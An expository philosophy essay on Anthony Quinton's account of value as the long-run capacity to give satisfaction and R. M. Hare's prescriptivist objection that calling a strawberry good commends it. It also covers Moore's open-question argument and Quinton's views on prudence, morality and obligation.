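# Value as the capacity to give satisfaction: Quinton's account and Hare's strawberry objection

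## What Quinton and Hare disagreed about

Anthony Quinton (1925–2010) and R. M. Hare (1919–2002) were Oxford philosophers who gave opposed accounts of what people are doing when they call something good. When someone bites into a strawberry and says, "This is a good strawberry", the remark has the same grammar as "This is a red strawberry", which reports a fact about the fruit that anyone with normal eyesight can check. Does "good" also report a fact? If so, is it the fact that the strawberry is sweet, that it pleases the people who eat it, or something else?

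Quinton thought that such remarks report facts. On his satisfaction account, to judge a thing good is fundamentally to claim that it has a capacity to give satisfaction in the long run. Hare thought that no factual claim could capture the whole meaning of "good". He held that calling a strawberry good commends it, which means the remark is intended to guide people's choice of strawberries, and that a description alone cannot do this.

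In *The Varieties of Value*, Quinton (1988) complained that philosophers had studied moral choice almost to the exclusion of every other kind, although most practical thinking is about non-moral choices, such as whether to take the apple or the banana, or whether to wear the white shirt or the striped one. In this dispute, a value judgement is any judgement, moral or not, that something is good, bad, better or worse.

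### Meaning and application

To analyse a judgement is to spell out what a person who makes it is claiming. For instance, to call someone a brother is to call him a male sibling. This analysis splits one idea into two simpler ones, and we can see from it what to look for to find out whether the judgement is true.

People easily confuse this with listing good things. White (1963), in *Toward Reunion in Philosophy*, considers several answers to the question "What is good?" Someone might point to one good thing, name a class of them, such as books, or, more cleverly, give a description that fits all good things and nothing else. Even that description would not give the meaning of "good". "Featherless biped" may fit all human beings and nothing else, but someone who calls Socrates a man does not mean that he is a featherless biped. Likewise, physicists can find the wavelength of light that yellow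 things reflect, but people who had never heard of wavelengths still knew what they meant by "yellow".

A grower who tells us that good strawberries are the sweet, ripe, firm ones has given us criteria for calling a strawberry good, but has not told us what we add when we call a sweet, ripe, firm strawberry good. The American philosopher Brand Blanshard illustrates this gap in *Three Theories of Goodness*. If a man says that the sky is blue, it would be absurd to ask him in virtue of what he calls it blue. But if he says that his holiday was good, the same question is natural, and he may answer that it was so pleasant.

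Quinton and Hare could therefore have agreed about which strawberries were good and about the criteria for judging them, and still have disagreed about what they meant by calling a strawberry good. The distinction also affects how to read Quinton. In his 1988 lecture he calls enjoyment or satisfaction "the ultimate basis of all value". That could be a claim about what "good" means or about what makes good things good, and an argument that refutes the first claim may not refute the second.

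### Three families of answer

Naturalists hold that value judgements state the kind of facts that observation and science can establish. Pigden's *Naturalism*, which discusses moral judgements in particular, divides the position into three claims: the judgements are true or false, some of them are true, and there are no special moral facts beyond the facts we can state in other terms. His definition includes people who think that goodness is God's approval. Philosophers have never agreed on what "natural" means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* lists eight ways of defining it. Naturalists also disagree about which facts value judgements state. Some choose facts about pleasure and pain, others facts about human needs and flourishing. The satisfaction account is a form of naturalism. If it is right, a tasting panel could in principle settle whether a strawberry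 is a good one, given honest answers and enough time.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore agreed that judgements of value are true or false but denied that natural facts make them so. He held that goodness is a simple quality with no parts, so nobody can define it, just as nobody can define yellow for a person who has never seen it. Unlike yellow, it is also non-natural. In Blanshard's example, a psychologist describing a man's character will note his strong devotion to duty but will not list the goodness of that devotion as a further item. Moore believed that all things good for their own sake share this same quality. Blanshard found this hard to accept. He could not believe that a flash of scientific understanding and a chocolate eclair contain an identical quality of goodness. Several able philosophers had also looked for the quality and could not find it, and Moore himself later wavered.

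Non-cognitivists, the remaining family, reject the assumption that a value judgement is mainly a statement. Emotivists think it expresses a feeling or influences the feelings of others. In Hare's view, called prescriptivism, it guides choice, as a command does, but can also describe. Price (2004) explains in *Richard Mervyn Hare* that where people share standards for judging a kind of thing, "good" also conveys that the thing meets them. For example, a greengrocer who promises good strawberries tells us something about the fruit.

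J. L. Mackie agreed with Moore that moral judgements claim to state facts, and concluded that all of them are false. Neither Quinton nor Hare adopted this error theory.

### Moore's open question

Moore published his argument against naturalism in 1903, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He applied it to two definitions of "good": "pleasant" and "what we desire to desire". The second was a real proposal, which Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, traces to a paper that Bertrand Russell read to a secret Cambridge society in 1897. Moore did not discuss long-run satisfaction, but he meant the argument to work against any definition, so we can apply it to Quinton's. With the premises that Pigden supplies, the argument runs as follows.

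1. Suppose that "good" means "satisfying in the long run".
2. Then "Is what satisfies in the long run good?" is the same question as "Is what satisfies in the long run satisfying in the long run?"
3. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see on reflection that they do. So everyone who understands the question should see that the answer is yes, as with "Are bachelors unmarried?"
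4. But people who understand the question can sensibly wonder about the answer.
5. So "good" does not mean "satisfying in the long run".
6. The meaning of a word like "good" is the property it stands for. So goodness is not the property of being satisfying in the long run, either.

Moore's argument depends on whether people really can wonder if something that satisfies is good. Imagine a town where everyone eats the same watery variety of strawberry with complete satisfaction, because nobody there has ever tasted another. A visitor accepts that they are satisfied but asks, "Yes, but are they good strawberries?" The visitor may be wrong to doubt it, but the doubt does not look like a failure to understand English, and that is all Moore needs. He allowed that whatever we desire to desire may in fact always be good, but he held that this would be a truth connecting two different things, which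 no definition could establish. He invited his readers to try any definition they liked, and he expected the question to stay open every time. Since he also thought it obvious that "good" means something, he concluded that it stands for something simple.

Moore had another argument, which readers often confuse with this one. If "good" meant "satisfying", then "Satisfying things are good" would be a tautology, and a tautology gives nobody a reason to pursue anything. Russell's example was the moralist who tells us to prefer the more evolved because it is better, when by "better" he means only "more evolved". As Pigden points out, this argument works against people who define "good" as some feature and then offer "things with that feature are good" as a reason for pursuing them, but not against a philosopher who only wants to explain what "good" means. Moore's argument resembles Hare's complaint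 about strawberries, and it needs its own answer even if the open question turns out to be harmless.

### Why a true analysis need not be obvious

A weakness of the open-question argument is its assumption that speakers can always see when two expressions mean the same. If they could, analysis would be a waste of time, because a true analysis would never tell competent speakers anything new. Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis. It was especially awkward for Moore, who spent much of his career analysing concepts. The standard reply to him, in Pigden's words, is that "What is analytic isn't always obvious."

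People follow rules of their native language that they could not state, and they might not recognise a rule if a linguist showed it to them. Someone who speaks the language perfectly can then think it an open question whether a sentence that breaks the rule is ungrammatical. Similarly, a person might use "good" all her life just as the satisfaction account predicts and still be surprised to hear the account.

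The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* reports an answer to this from W. D. Ross, who shared Moore's view of goodness. Once we accept a correct definition, it stops seeming informative, and we see that "A bachelor is an unmarried man" told us nothing. This never happens with "good". Even a person who is sure that only pleasure is good does not come to hear "Pleasure is good" as "Pleasure is pleasure". Ross has a point, but "bachelor" is very easy to define. It is much less clear that a correct definition must stop seeming informative when it is long and the word has as many uses as "good" has.

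The step from a difference in meaning to a difference in properties is weaker still. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, but chemists found by experiment that they stand for the same stuff. Goodness might likewise be the capacity to satisfy, even if that is not what "good" means. Derek Parfit replied that water is a special case. The idea of water is the idea of whatever explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves, which leaves a gap that H2O fills. He thought the idea of goodness has no such gap, but a naturalist can fairly reply that whether it has one is exactly what is in dispute.

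Pigden thinks that a more modest argument survives. If some competent speakers can conceive of a thing's having a certain feature without being good, that is evidence, though not proof, that "good" does not mean having the feature. He uses this argument against David Lewis, who defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions (*Dispositional theories of value*, 2009, first read in 1989). Pigden observes that Martin Luther would have thought it ridiculous to take the desires of unredeemed human beings, however idealised, as a guide to the good. Luther may have been mistaken, but he was not contradicting himself. The satisfaction account is open to the same argument because it too explains a thing's value by how the thing affects people, and a critic who is pessimistic enough about human nature can always say that what satisfies us may be worthless.

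Quinton's side must then explain why the question seems open if it is really closed. Non-cognitivists can explain this by pointing out that I can grant that a strawberry will satisfy me without yet having decided in its favour, and until I decide, I still have reason to ask "But is it good?" Moore never explained his argument in this way, but Hare did think that Moore had noticed something important. Kovesi, a critic of the sharp division between facts and values, quotes Hare's remark that the purposes for which we use "good" rule out certain positions about its meaning. Similarly, according to McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, the most influential later defenders of the argument rely on the trouble naturalists have in explaining the role of ethical concepts in deliberation. This matters more to the quarrel between Quinton and Hare than whether the original argument is sound,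 because Hare needed only the premise that "good" guides choice and a description by itself does not, rather than Moore's assumption that meanings are transparent.

### Oxford after the war

By the time Quinton and Hare took up the subject, British philosophers had largely accepted the criticism of naturalism in Moore's book but dropped his own theory of value. Thomas Baldwin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that in the period to about 1960 Moore seemed to have refuted naturalism, but his non-natural quality seemed too strange to believe in, so the only option left was to treat value judgements as something other than reports of an objective reality.

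Hare returned to Balliol College after three and a half years as a prisoner of war and soon became a fellow. Price writes that he took from the emotivists the view that there are no moral facts in any robust sense. From lectures and articles on Kant, he learned that commands can follow from one another logically, so moral reasoning could be possible without moral facts. He combined these ideas in *The Language of Morals* (1952), and for much of his career his prescriptivism was an important part of what British philosophy students had to learn.

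Quinton became a fellow of All Souls in 1949 and taught at New College from 1955 to 1978, and he worked at the same university as Hare for more than thirty years. He had queued early for the lectures of J. L. Austin, the leading Oxford student of ordinary language, but he came to dislike the narrowness of the philosophy that grew up around such work. Glover (2012), in *Anthony Meredith Quinton*, describes Quinton's 1973 book, *The Nature of Things*, as a conscious reaction against this narrowness. The book gives a naturalistic account of values, in which values guide conduct through their links with desires.

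In his 1988 lecture, Quinton was still objecting that non-cognitivists had dominated ethics in the English-speaking world for half a century, treating moral convictions as "interjections or imperatives" although they look like statements. He did not name Hare there, though Hare was the obvious example. He suggested that philosophers had gone wrong partly by comparing moral judgements with judgements about high art, where people disagree endlessly. If they had looked at how people judge food, clothing and furniture, they would have found much less disagreement and might have concluded differently.

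## Quinton's account: value as the capacity to give satisfaction

### Where Quinton states the account

Quinton set out his view of value piecemeal, mostly in works on other subjects. The plainest statement is in *Utilitarian Ethics* (1973), a short book on utilitarianism, the doctrine that right actions are the ones that contribute most to general happiness. Quinton says there that a person who calls something a good car is claiming that it "would prove satisfying to anyone who wanted" one. He treats a good headache-reliever in the same way. This is a claim about what the judgement means, so it goes further than his 1988 remark that satisfaction is the basis of all value. He could have made that remark while thinking that "good" meant something else.

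Quinton brings in the long run when he turns from good cars to what is good for a person. A person's good, he says, is what it would be rational for him to want. Quinton first describes this as whatever would in fact satisfy the person, whether he realises it or not, and then more fully as whatever gives the most satisfaction to his whole system of likes and dislikes "through the totality of its consequences". In the 1988 lecture, Quinton writes similarly about choosing a career, a spouse or a place to live, the decisions on which a person's "long-run happiness or well-being" depends.

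The satisfaction account is partly a reconstruction, because it joins these passages into a single claim about a thing's long-run capacity to satisfy. Quinton does not mention later effects when he discusses cars. He brings up later effects only to explain what is good for a person, not what "good car" means.

Quinton refers readers to a chapter of *The Nature of Things*, which defends a form of materialism, for his full case against Moore's view. In *Minds are a problem*, a review of that book, Price (1973) says that Quinton gives material objects full membership of his world and relegates universals, minds and values to "a sort of metaphysical second division". Treating value as a capacity to satisfy suits this programme well. Nobody thinks that the solubility of sugar is a further thing in addition to the sugar, and if the goodness of a strawberry is the same sort of capacity, a materialist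 does not have to count it as a further thing either. Price thought that values gave Quinton little trouble, but he expected the utilitarianism to annoy some people. Glover reports that Quinton based his utilitarianism on the supposed tautology that all desires are for satisfaction, a step Glover found slightly brisk.

### What "capacity" adds

"Would prove satisfying" describes what would happen if someone used the thing. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. Sugar is soluble even in a dry tin, because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Similarly, a strawberry that rots in the field may have been good, since it would have pleased people who like strawberries if they had eaten it.

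Every disposition depends on conditions, and Quinton supplies one by requiring that the car satisfy people who want a car. If a man has no wish to drive, his indifference is no evidence that the car is bad. Quinton does not list the other conditions, though he knew they matter. He observes elsewhere that a man who wants a glass of wine will not be satisfied if someone knocks him out and pours it down his throat. For a strawberry, we would presumably have to add that the eater is awake, can taste and has no allergy, and that the fruit is not a week old. We should be able to list these conditions without using the word "good", just as toxicologists can say what "poisonous" means without first deciding which things are poisons. The list has to avoid the word because defining the right conditions as those in which good strawberries satisfy people would be circular.

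People also differ in what satisfies them. Quinton gives the example of a woman who would make Smith very happy and Jones miserable, and so would be a good wife for Smith but not for Jones. He thinks we can drop the "for" only where everyone feels the same satisfaction. So a person who says only "This is a good strawberry" is assuming that people who like strawberries like much the same things in them. If half of them prefer sharp fruit and half prefer sweet, the accurate remark about a sweet one is that it is a good strawberry for people who like them sweet.

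Moore thought that something could be good even if nobody could ever enjoy it. He imagined two worlds, one entirely beautiful and the other entirely ugly, which no human being could ever see, and he found it self-evident that it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. Quinton replied that it might be more rational to prefer the ugly one, because it would be a safe dumping-ground for ugliness, whereas locking beauty away from everyone who could enjoy it would be a deplorable waste. He also doubted whether it makes sense to suppose that a world exists if nobody could experience it even in principle. The rotten strawberry is a different case, because someone could have eaten it. Moore could fairly answer that unseen beauty is a waste only if the value of beauty lies in people's enjoying it, which is the point in dispute. Quinton's reply does show that, on his view, nothing has any value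 apart from what it could do for a being with experiences.

### Why "satisfaction" and not "pleasure"

In his lecture, Quinton gives three reasons for not describing all values as kinds of pleasure. All three concern the connotations of the word "pleasure" more than its strict meaning.

1. "Pleasure" suggests passive enjoyment, but people find their most intense and lasting satisfactions in activity and, if they are lucky, in their work. We ordinarily contrast work with pleasure, as immigration officials do when they ask travellers why they have come.
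2. "Pleasure" makes people think first of the body. Quinton blames this on religious asceticism.
3. "Pleasure" suggests something that happens in an instant, but most satisfactions have a structure. A person listening to a symphony or eating a good dinner is not ordinarily having a series of momentary delights whose values add up to the value of the whole.

Fifteen years earlier, Quinton had been willing to keep the word "pleasure" and use it broadly. The pleasures of eating, drinking, sex and rest involve bodily sensation, and almost everyone enjoys them. They need no training, and they are intense but short. Stamp-collecting, deep-sea fishing and playing the cello are literally pleasures too, although they take effort and skill and many people do not care for them. Friendship and professional achievement give a third kind of pleasure, which is a steady background to whatever else we are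 doing.

These things have no sensation in common, and Quinton did not think they needed one. He called pleasure a relation, not a stuff. A man who turns down the coffee, the steak and kidney pudding and the swimming pool because he wants pleasure by itself is talking nonsense, like a businessman who hopes to cut costs without cutting the cost of anything in particular. This also helps with Blanshard's puzzle about the flash of understanding and the chocolate eclair. If Quinton is right, the two need only have in common that somebody takes satisfaction in each.

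Using such a wide word risks making the account trivial. Quinton raised this problem about J. S. Mill, the Victorian utilitarian, who argued that people desire nothing but pleasure. Quinton thought this true only in the weakest and most inclusive sense of "pleasure", in which it is a tautology, and he doubted that anything controversial could follow from it. A critic could likewise object that if "satisfaction" covers whatever people are glad to have, we learn very little from hearing that good things give it.

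Quinton's best defence is that people can want a thing and then find that it does not satisfy them. When this happens, he says, a rational person looks for an explanation in the circumstances and, if he finds none, wants that kind of thing less in future. In the lecture, Quinton says that to want something is to ascribe some sort of value to it, and that the ascription may be mistaken. So he is not saying that a thing is good because people want it. A child who longs for an unripe strawberry because it is large is wrong about its value, and will find this out by eating it.

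Quinton does not always use "satisfaction" in the same way. He rejects the utilitarians' assumption that happiness is a sum of pleasures, and says that a man is happy to the extent that his deeper and more persistent desires are satisfied, or that he knows they easily could be. Here "satisfied" means that he has got what he wanted. In the lecture, Quinton pairs "satisfaction" with "enjoyment", which makes it sound more like something a person feels. If a parent wants her children to do well after her death, and they do, her desire is satisfied but she does not feel anything.

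### What "in the long run" adds

A strawberry might taste wonderful and make us ill the next day, and a car might be a joy for a month and a misery for ten years. "In the long run" is there to make the later effects count. Quinton gave no formula for this, but we can reconstruct one from what he says. For a thing x,

V(x) = Σᵢ Σₜ E[s(i, t, x)]

Here V(x) is the value of x, and s is the satisfaction that person i gets from x during period t, which is negative for discomfort or disappointment. E is the expected amount, found by multiplying each possible amount by its probability and adding the results. The two Σ signs mean that we add over all periods and then over all people.

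Suppose one variety of strawberry gives a person 10 units of satisfaction when he eats it, but carries a one-in-ten chance of a stomach ache worth −50. Its value for him is 10 − 5 = 5. A second variety that gives 7 units and has no after-effects has a value of 7, so it is the better strawberry, although the first tastes better.

Quinton's texts support some parts of this account more firmly than others. He would not have discounted satisfaction merely because it comes later. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, listed both nearness in time and certainty among the things to consider in measuring a pleasure. Quinton agrees with those who found nearness redundant, because once we have allowed for the lower certainty of distant pleasures, their distance makes no difference.

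The use of probabilities comes from his discussion of right action. Quinton borrows a distinction from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis and asks whether the right act is the one that actually has the best consequences, the one that can reasonably be expected to have them, or the one that the agent expects to have them. He favours the second, because people have to decide before the consequences occur. In his example, a frail great-aunt is carrying the newborn Adolf Hitler when she slips, and she must either drop him fatally or take a painful fall herself. Almost everyone would have been better off if she had dropped him, but she could not have known that, and she was right to take the fall.

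This reasoning needs a change before it applies to strawberries. Quinton accepts that the rightness of an act depends on what people could know at the time. But if scientists discovered that a popular variety of strawberry caused illness thirty years later, we would conclude that it had never been as good as we thought. So although the probabilities have to reflect the chooser's evidence when we judge a choice, they have to describe what a thing would really do to people when we judge the thing itself.

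The adding is less secure. Bentham spoke of the "dimensions" of pleasure, but Quinton objects that they lack a common unit of the kind that height and width share, so we cannot say how much intensity is worth how much duration. He thinks we can compare pleasures only in an overall and impressionistic way, and he values Bentham's list as a reminder of what to take into account. The numbers in the strawberry example are therefore only an illustration. If the value of a symphony is not the sum of the values of its moments, each period t must be long enough to contain a whole symphony or a whole dinner.

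The sum over people is the part of the formula furthest from what Quinton wrote about cars. A good car is one that would satisfy anyone who wanted a car, and we can check this one person at a time, without adding anything up. When tastes differ, this test gives no general verdict, whereas the formula always produces a number. Quinton needed the sum for morality. He suggested that what is desirable for a person is what would satisfy anyone in his place, and that what is morally desirable is what would satisfy everyone. He called this step a "natural extension", but admitted that this is not an argument and that a doubter might suspect a confusion between "anyone" and "everyone". Mill had confused the two when he argued that since each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to all. Quinton remarked that although every man finds his own dreams fascinating,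 it does not follow that everyone's dreams are fascinating to everyone.

People often object that adding up satisfaction leaves out how it is distributed. Quinton answers that we distribute goods, such as oranges, rather than satisfaction itself. A second orange usually satisfies a man less than the first, so if a hundred similar people are to share a hundred oranges, total satisfaction will normally be greatest when each gets one. If one man is starving and another has just had a large meal, the total will be greater if the starving man gets both of their oranges, and most people would think that fair. But Quinton admits that the total can be greater when people are paid according to talents they happened to be born with, and he concludes that justice is harder for a utilitarian to explain than Mill supposed.

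### Six kinds of value

So far the account has treated all good things alike, but Quinton wanted to show how different they are. In the lecture he lists six kinds of value, having compared the lists of C. I. Lewis, R. B. Perry and G. H. von Wright. He regards his own list as representative but not complete. The strawberry examples here are not Quinton's.

| Kind of value | What has it | Example |
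|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | simple pleasure or enjoyment | the taste of a ripe strawberry |
| Aesthetic | what satisfies disinterested contemplation | the look of a full bowl |
| Medical | health of body and mind | not having scurvy |
| Technical | efficiency in pursuing any valuable end | a quick way of removing the stalks |
| Economic | material benefit or advantage | a crop that sells well |
| Intellectual | knowledge | knowing which soil suits the plants |

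Quinton calls the first three the more elemental cases of value, in which enjoyment or satisfaction is directly present. The other three have mostly derivative value, as means to the elemental kind. A tool for removing stalks is worth having because people enjoy the strawberries, and if nobody enjoyed anything, no tool would have any value.

The division is not perfectly clean, and Quinton does not claim that it is. He describes only "much of" economic and intellectual value as derivative. He says people want knowledge for its own sake, but that it is more fundamentally valuable as a means, because skilled action depends on knowing what causes what. Health is the hardest of the six to place. Quinton counts medical disvalue as elemental and explains it as pain and inability to function. Pain is clearly elemental, but people who cannot bend a knee may feel nothing unpleasant and mind only because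 they can no longer dance or climb the stairs, in which case the value of a working knee looks derivative.

Quinton deliberately leaves morality off his list, although Perry, C. I. Lewis and von Wright all included it in theirs. The omission follows from his view of what morality is for.

### Prudence and morality

Quinton takes from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, the point that prudence and benevolence are second-order, unlike particular desires such as hunger. A prudent person tries to satisfy his own desires as fully as possible over his whole life, and a benevolent person tries to satisfy other people's, so neither would have anything to do unless somebody already wanted something. For the same reason, Quinton says that prudence and morality, so far as they aim at the greatest good of one person or of everyone, have no value of their own to pursue. He calls them "devices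 of rational selection", which people use to choose among the values they already have.

Prudence in this sense is not selfishness. Quinton calls people self-interested if they care unusually little about other people's claims to competitive goods, such as money and status, which one person can have only if another goes without. But much of what people want is not competitive. When a scientist makes a discovery out of curiosity, other people usually gain from it. When a mother wants her children to be happy, their satisfaction is part of what she wants. A prudent person who has such desires will do a good deal for others. Prudence is not mere caution either, though Quinton concedes that the word suggests it. His prudent person is trying to have a good life, and may need to take risks to get one.

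Quinton then places prudence above morality. He says that living rationally includes deciding how large a part morality should play in one's life. He knows this conflicts with the common belief that moral reasons override all others, and he tries to show that the belief cannot mean what its defenders want it to mean.

1. It may mean that moral reasons do in fact win whenever they conflict with other reasons. But often they lose.
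2. It may mean that they should win. Then we have to ask what kind of "should" this is.
3. If it is a moral "should", we are being told only that morality requires us to do what morality requires, which is empty.
4. So it must be a prudential "should", and moral reasons override the others only when it is prudent to let them.

The last step is the weak one. A defender of morality can say that the "should" is neither moral nor prudential, and that moral reasons take priority because they are the strongest reasons, whoever's good they serve. Quinton could reply that by "prudence" he means acting on the strongest reasons, all things considered. But he defines prudence as the pursuit of one's own greatest good over one's whole life, and his opponent doubts that the strongest reasons always serve that end.

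Quinton does not expect his ranking to make people behave badly. A prudent person, he argues, will let the central part of morality override everything else. Doing so satisfies some of our basic impulses, helps us to be the sort of people we want to be, protects us from other people's hostility, and preserves the practices on which cooperation depends. In the earlier book, he says that each of us has good prudential reason not to injure others, and perhaps to relieve their suffering when the sacrifice is not too great, but that most of us have no such reason to live like saints. He also notes that a few people, whom he calls psychopaths, have not responded to moral education and can be happy while knowing that they have made others suffer. If such a person can also escape detection, it is hard to see what reason Quinton could give them to behave decently.

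### Obligation, charity and generosity

Quinton thinks that all value comes from satisfaction, but he denies that we must always do whatever produces the most of it. He calls that view "moral totalitarianism". It implies that in every situation there is something we morally ought to do, and that everything else is wrong. A man who spends Saturday in his garden when he could have been collecting for famine relief would therefore have done wrong. To avoid this conclusion, Quinton divides morality into three fields.

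Obligation requires us not to harm other people. It covers the almost universal rules against killing, injuring, stealing, deceiving and slandering, and also the duty to keep promises, since people who have relied on a promise usually suffer if we break it. Charity is the relief of harm that we did not cause. Opportunities for it are unlimited, and probably nobody has ever taken all of theirs. Charitable people deserve admiration, but doing less is not wicked in the way that neglecting an obligation is. Generosity is adding to the happiness of people who are not suffering. Quinton cites Karl Popper's remark that we do not feel morally required to make reasonably contented people happier. He also thinks that most of the positive good in the world comes from other motives, such as affection, ambition and the love of knowledge.

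Quinton also has a practical reason for separating obligation from charity. If we insist on conduct that we can reasonably only encourage, we weaken the more important demands, and people who face an impossibly high standard will probably behave worse overall. He observes that the first Christians did aspire to sainthood, but believed that the world was about to end.

The division shows that we cannot derive our duties from the satisfaction account alone. If I bring strawberries to a contented neighbour, I produce satisfaction, which is good on Quinton's account, but I would have done nothing wrong by eating them myself. Someone could accept everything he says about the word "good" and still reject utilitarianism as a theory of duty. The division also distinguishes suffering from enjoyment in a way the formula does not. Causing a unit of pain and failing to provide a unit of pleasure lower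 the sum by the same amount, but normally only causing the pain breaches an obligation.

### Health and the limits of disagreement

Quinton thought philosophers were mistaken both in comparing morality with high art and in assuming that experts can find definite answers to questions about efficiency, economic benefit and health. Morality looks hopelessly disputed when compared with these practical questions, just as it looks like a matter of taste when compared with new paintings that people have not yet had time to get used to.

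Health is Quinton's main example. Quinton noticed that pathology textbooks tend to define disease as a marked departure from the average, which makes it sound purely statistical. But pathologists do not keep to this definition, since very few people are two metres tall or have red hair and no doctor treats them for it. Nor does the definition explain why doctors should try to bring everyone to the average condition. In Quinton's view, they are right to do so only in so far as people generally want to be in that condition, or enjoy being in it, or it leads to some lasting state that they enjoy. This agrees with Quinton's 1973 claim that "healthy" means "in a good bodily condition". The word already contains a value judgement, and the satisfaction account explains what that judgement is about.

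Since people want and enjoy different things, one person's health could be another person's illness. A slightly stiff finger may not matter to a lawyer but be a disaster for a violinist. Measuring the average stiffness of fingers would hide this disagreement without resolving it. But Quinton thought such disputes were comparatively marginal, because so few things are relevant: pain, loss of function and death in medicine, and time and cost in efficiency. He wanted readers to see morality the same way, with wide agreement and real disputes in marginal cases.

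This may explain the appeal of non-cognitivism, but it does not refute the theory, since people who agree about which strawberries are good can still disagree about what calling them good means. Quinton criticized non-cognitivism more directly in *Utilitarian Ethics*, where he does name Hare. According to Quinton, Hare's theory implies that people choose their ultimate values rather than discover them. They can hold any principles, as long as they are sincere and apply them to everyone alike, and moral agreement between two people is something of an accident.

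He also thought that such theories explain only half of what they set out to explain. If a moral judgement is a sort of command to everyone, including the speaker, we can see why the speaker acts on it. But Quinton could not see why it should affect a listener, unless the listener already shares the speaker's attitudes, fears him or hopes to please him. A greengrocer who tells a customer that the strawberries will satisfy her does not depend on any of these. If she believes him and wants strawberries, she has a reason to buy them, and in Quinton's view a thing's pleasantness is always a reason to pursue it.

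## Hare's account and the strawberry argument

Quinton could not see why a sort of command should affect a listener who does not share the speaker's attitudes. Hare could have answered that this is a fair complaint against the emotivists but not against him. The American emotivist Charles Stevenson, as Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) explains in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, took "This is good" to mean "I approve of this; do so as well", and thought that people say such things to influence one another. Hare objected that telling people to do something is different from getting them to do it. His example, which Price repeats in *Richard Mervyn Hare*, was a schoolmaster who tells his pupils to be silent as he leaves the room, hoping that they will disobey so that he can beat them. He has still told them to be silent. Likewise, a greengrocer who calls his strawberries good has commended them, even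 if the customer distrusts him and walks out. Hare therefore needs to explain what a person accepts when she accepts a commendation, but not why commendations affect people.

### Telling someone what to choose

Hare grouped commands, advice and instructions together as ways of telling someone to do something, and contrasted them with telling someone that something is so. If the greengrocer says that the strawberries are sweet and they turn out to be sour, his remark was wrong. If he tells the customer to take the box on the left and she takes the one on the right, that does not make his remark false, and if anything has gone wrong, it is what she did.

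Hare called a remark prescriptive if it entails at least one imperative, alone or together with factual premises. He called it descriptive to the extent that the facts that make it correct also fix its meaning. "This is a good strawberry" can be both. In *The Language of Morals* he similarly defined "better" so that calling A a better strawberry than B means, roughly, that anyone choosing a strawberry ought not to take B when he could have A. On this definition, a man allergic to strawberries can sincerely call one better than another, because he is not choosing one.

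Hare's case against naturalism relies on the logical rule that no imperative follows from premises unless at least one of them is an imperative. "Take this one" does not follow from "This strawberry is the ripest" alone, but it does if we add "Take the ripest". Hare allowed some exceptions, including hypothetical imperatives such as "If you want a ripe strawberry, take this one", which can follow from facts alone. But if calling a strawberry good entails an imperative without an "if" for people choosing strawberries, and no description does, then "good" cannot be purely descriptive.

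Hare knew that descriptions affect what we do. He observed that you will get a man to take off his trousers sooner by telling him that a scorpion has crawled up the leg than by ordering him to undress. But this works only because the man does not want a scorpion in his trousers. Hare gave another example in *Moral Thinking* (1981). The fact that a hotel faces the sea could be a reason for taking a room there, but someone who dislikes looking at the sea can sincerely agree that it faces the sea and stay elsewhere. If he agrees that it is the better hotel but books the other one, although the price and everything else are equal, we will doubt that he meant what he said. Hare thought that this connection between accepting a commendation and choosing accordingly was part of the meaning of "better".

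Most people's first objection is that we often fail to do what we think we ought to do. A man may say that he ought to buy the strawberries and then buy the cake. Hare first replied that such a person either cannot help himself or is using "ought" in a weakened sense. In one such sense, the word is in invisible inverted commas, and "I ought to buy the strawberries" means only that most people would approve of buying them. Hare later accepted that different things go wrong in different cases. Price troubled him by pointing out that "He ought to have got home by now" does not entail "He has got home by now". Price suspects that Hare treated "ought" as if it were "must", perhaps because he was so conscientious himself. A looser connection between judgment and action might still distinguish "good" from a description. For instance, calling a strawberry good might express a preference for it that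 the speaker need not always act on.

### One meaning, many criteria

According to Foster's *Ethical Naturalism Revisited*, Hare gave the descriptive meaning of "good strawberry" as "sweet, juicy, firm, red, large, and ripe strawberry". We look for different features in other kinds of thing, such as honesty in a person. If "good" meant the features we look for, it would have a different meaning in "good strawberry", "good car" and "good person", and a child who had learned the word from strawberries would have to learn it again for cars. But someone who has never seen a hygrometer, an instrument for measuring humidity, understands that a person who calls one good is commending it, even though he does not know what for. Hare explained this by saying that "good" has a constant meaning, which is to commend, while the criteria vary with the kind of thing.

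Some nouns give us part of the criteria for judging the things they name. We cannot fully explain what a knife or a hygrometer is without saying what it is for, and its purpose gives us some idea of what a good one would be like. But even when we know what kind of thing we are judging, we may have to choose between standards. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare points out that "a good driver" may mean someone who can make a car do whatever he wants, someone who also takes care not to endanger or annoy other people, or someone who follows the Highway Code. Two people who apply different standards could therefore agree about everything a driver does but disagree about whether he is a good one.

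The distinction also makes sense of changes in taste. Suppose everyone has always prized large strawberries, and then a cook says that small ones are better. If "large" were part of what "good" means, he would be contradicting himself. On Hare's view he is recommending a new standard, and people who reject it still understand him.

In "Descriptivism" (1963), Hare tried to show that a person could learn the criteria for calling something good without learning to commend it. He imagined a wine, Colombey-les-deux-églises 1972, which people call good because of its distinctive taste, and supposed that chemists could one day manufacture the taste and add it to other wines. We could then teach someone to recognise the taste by lining up samples and telling him which ones had it. He could learn this whether or not he liked the taste or thought it made a wine any better. Two people who had learned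 it could agree that the wine had the taste and disagree about whether it was good, so "good wine" does not mean "wine with that taste".

We could train a man in the same way to pick out all the strawberries that growers call good. Suppose he concludes that "good" is the name of a flavour, like "salty". He will sort the fruit correctly, but he will not see why customers keep asking for the good ones, and he will find nothing odd in "These are better than those, so as a rule choose those". Hare would say that the man knows every criterion for calling a strawberry good but does not know what "good" means. Hare made a similar remark about morality in *Moral Thinking*, that someone who thinks an act's wrongness is no reason not to do it has not fully grasped the word "wrong".

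People can also grasp the evaluative part of a word's meaning before they know what the word applies to. Hare's example is a learner driver whose instructor tells him not to cause avoidable inconvenience. The learner understands that inconvenience is bad, but he does not know which situations count as inconvenient until he has done some driving.

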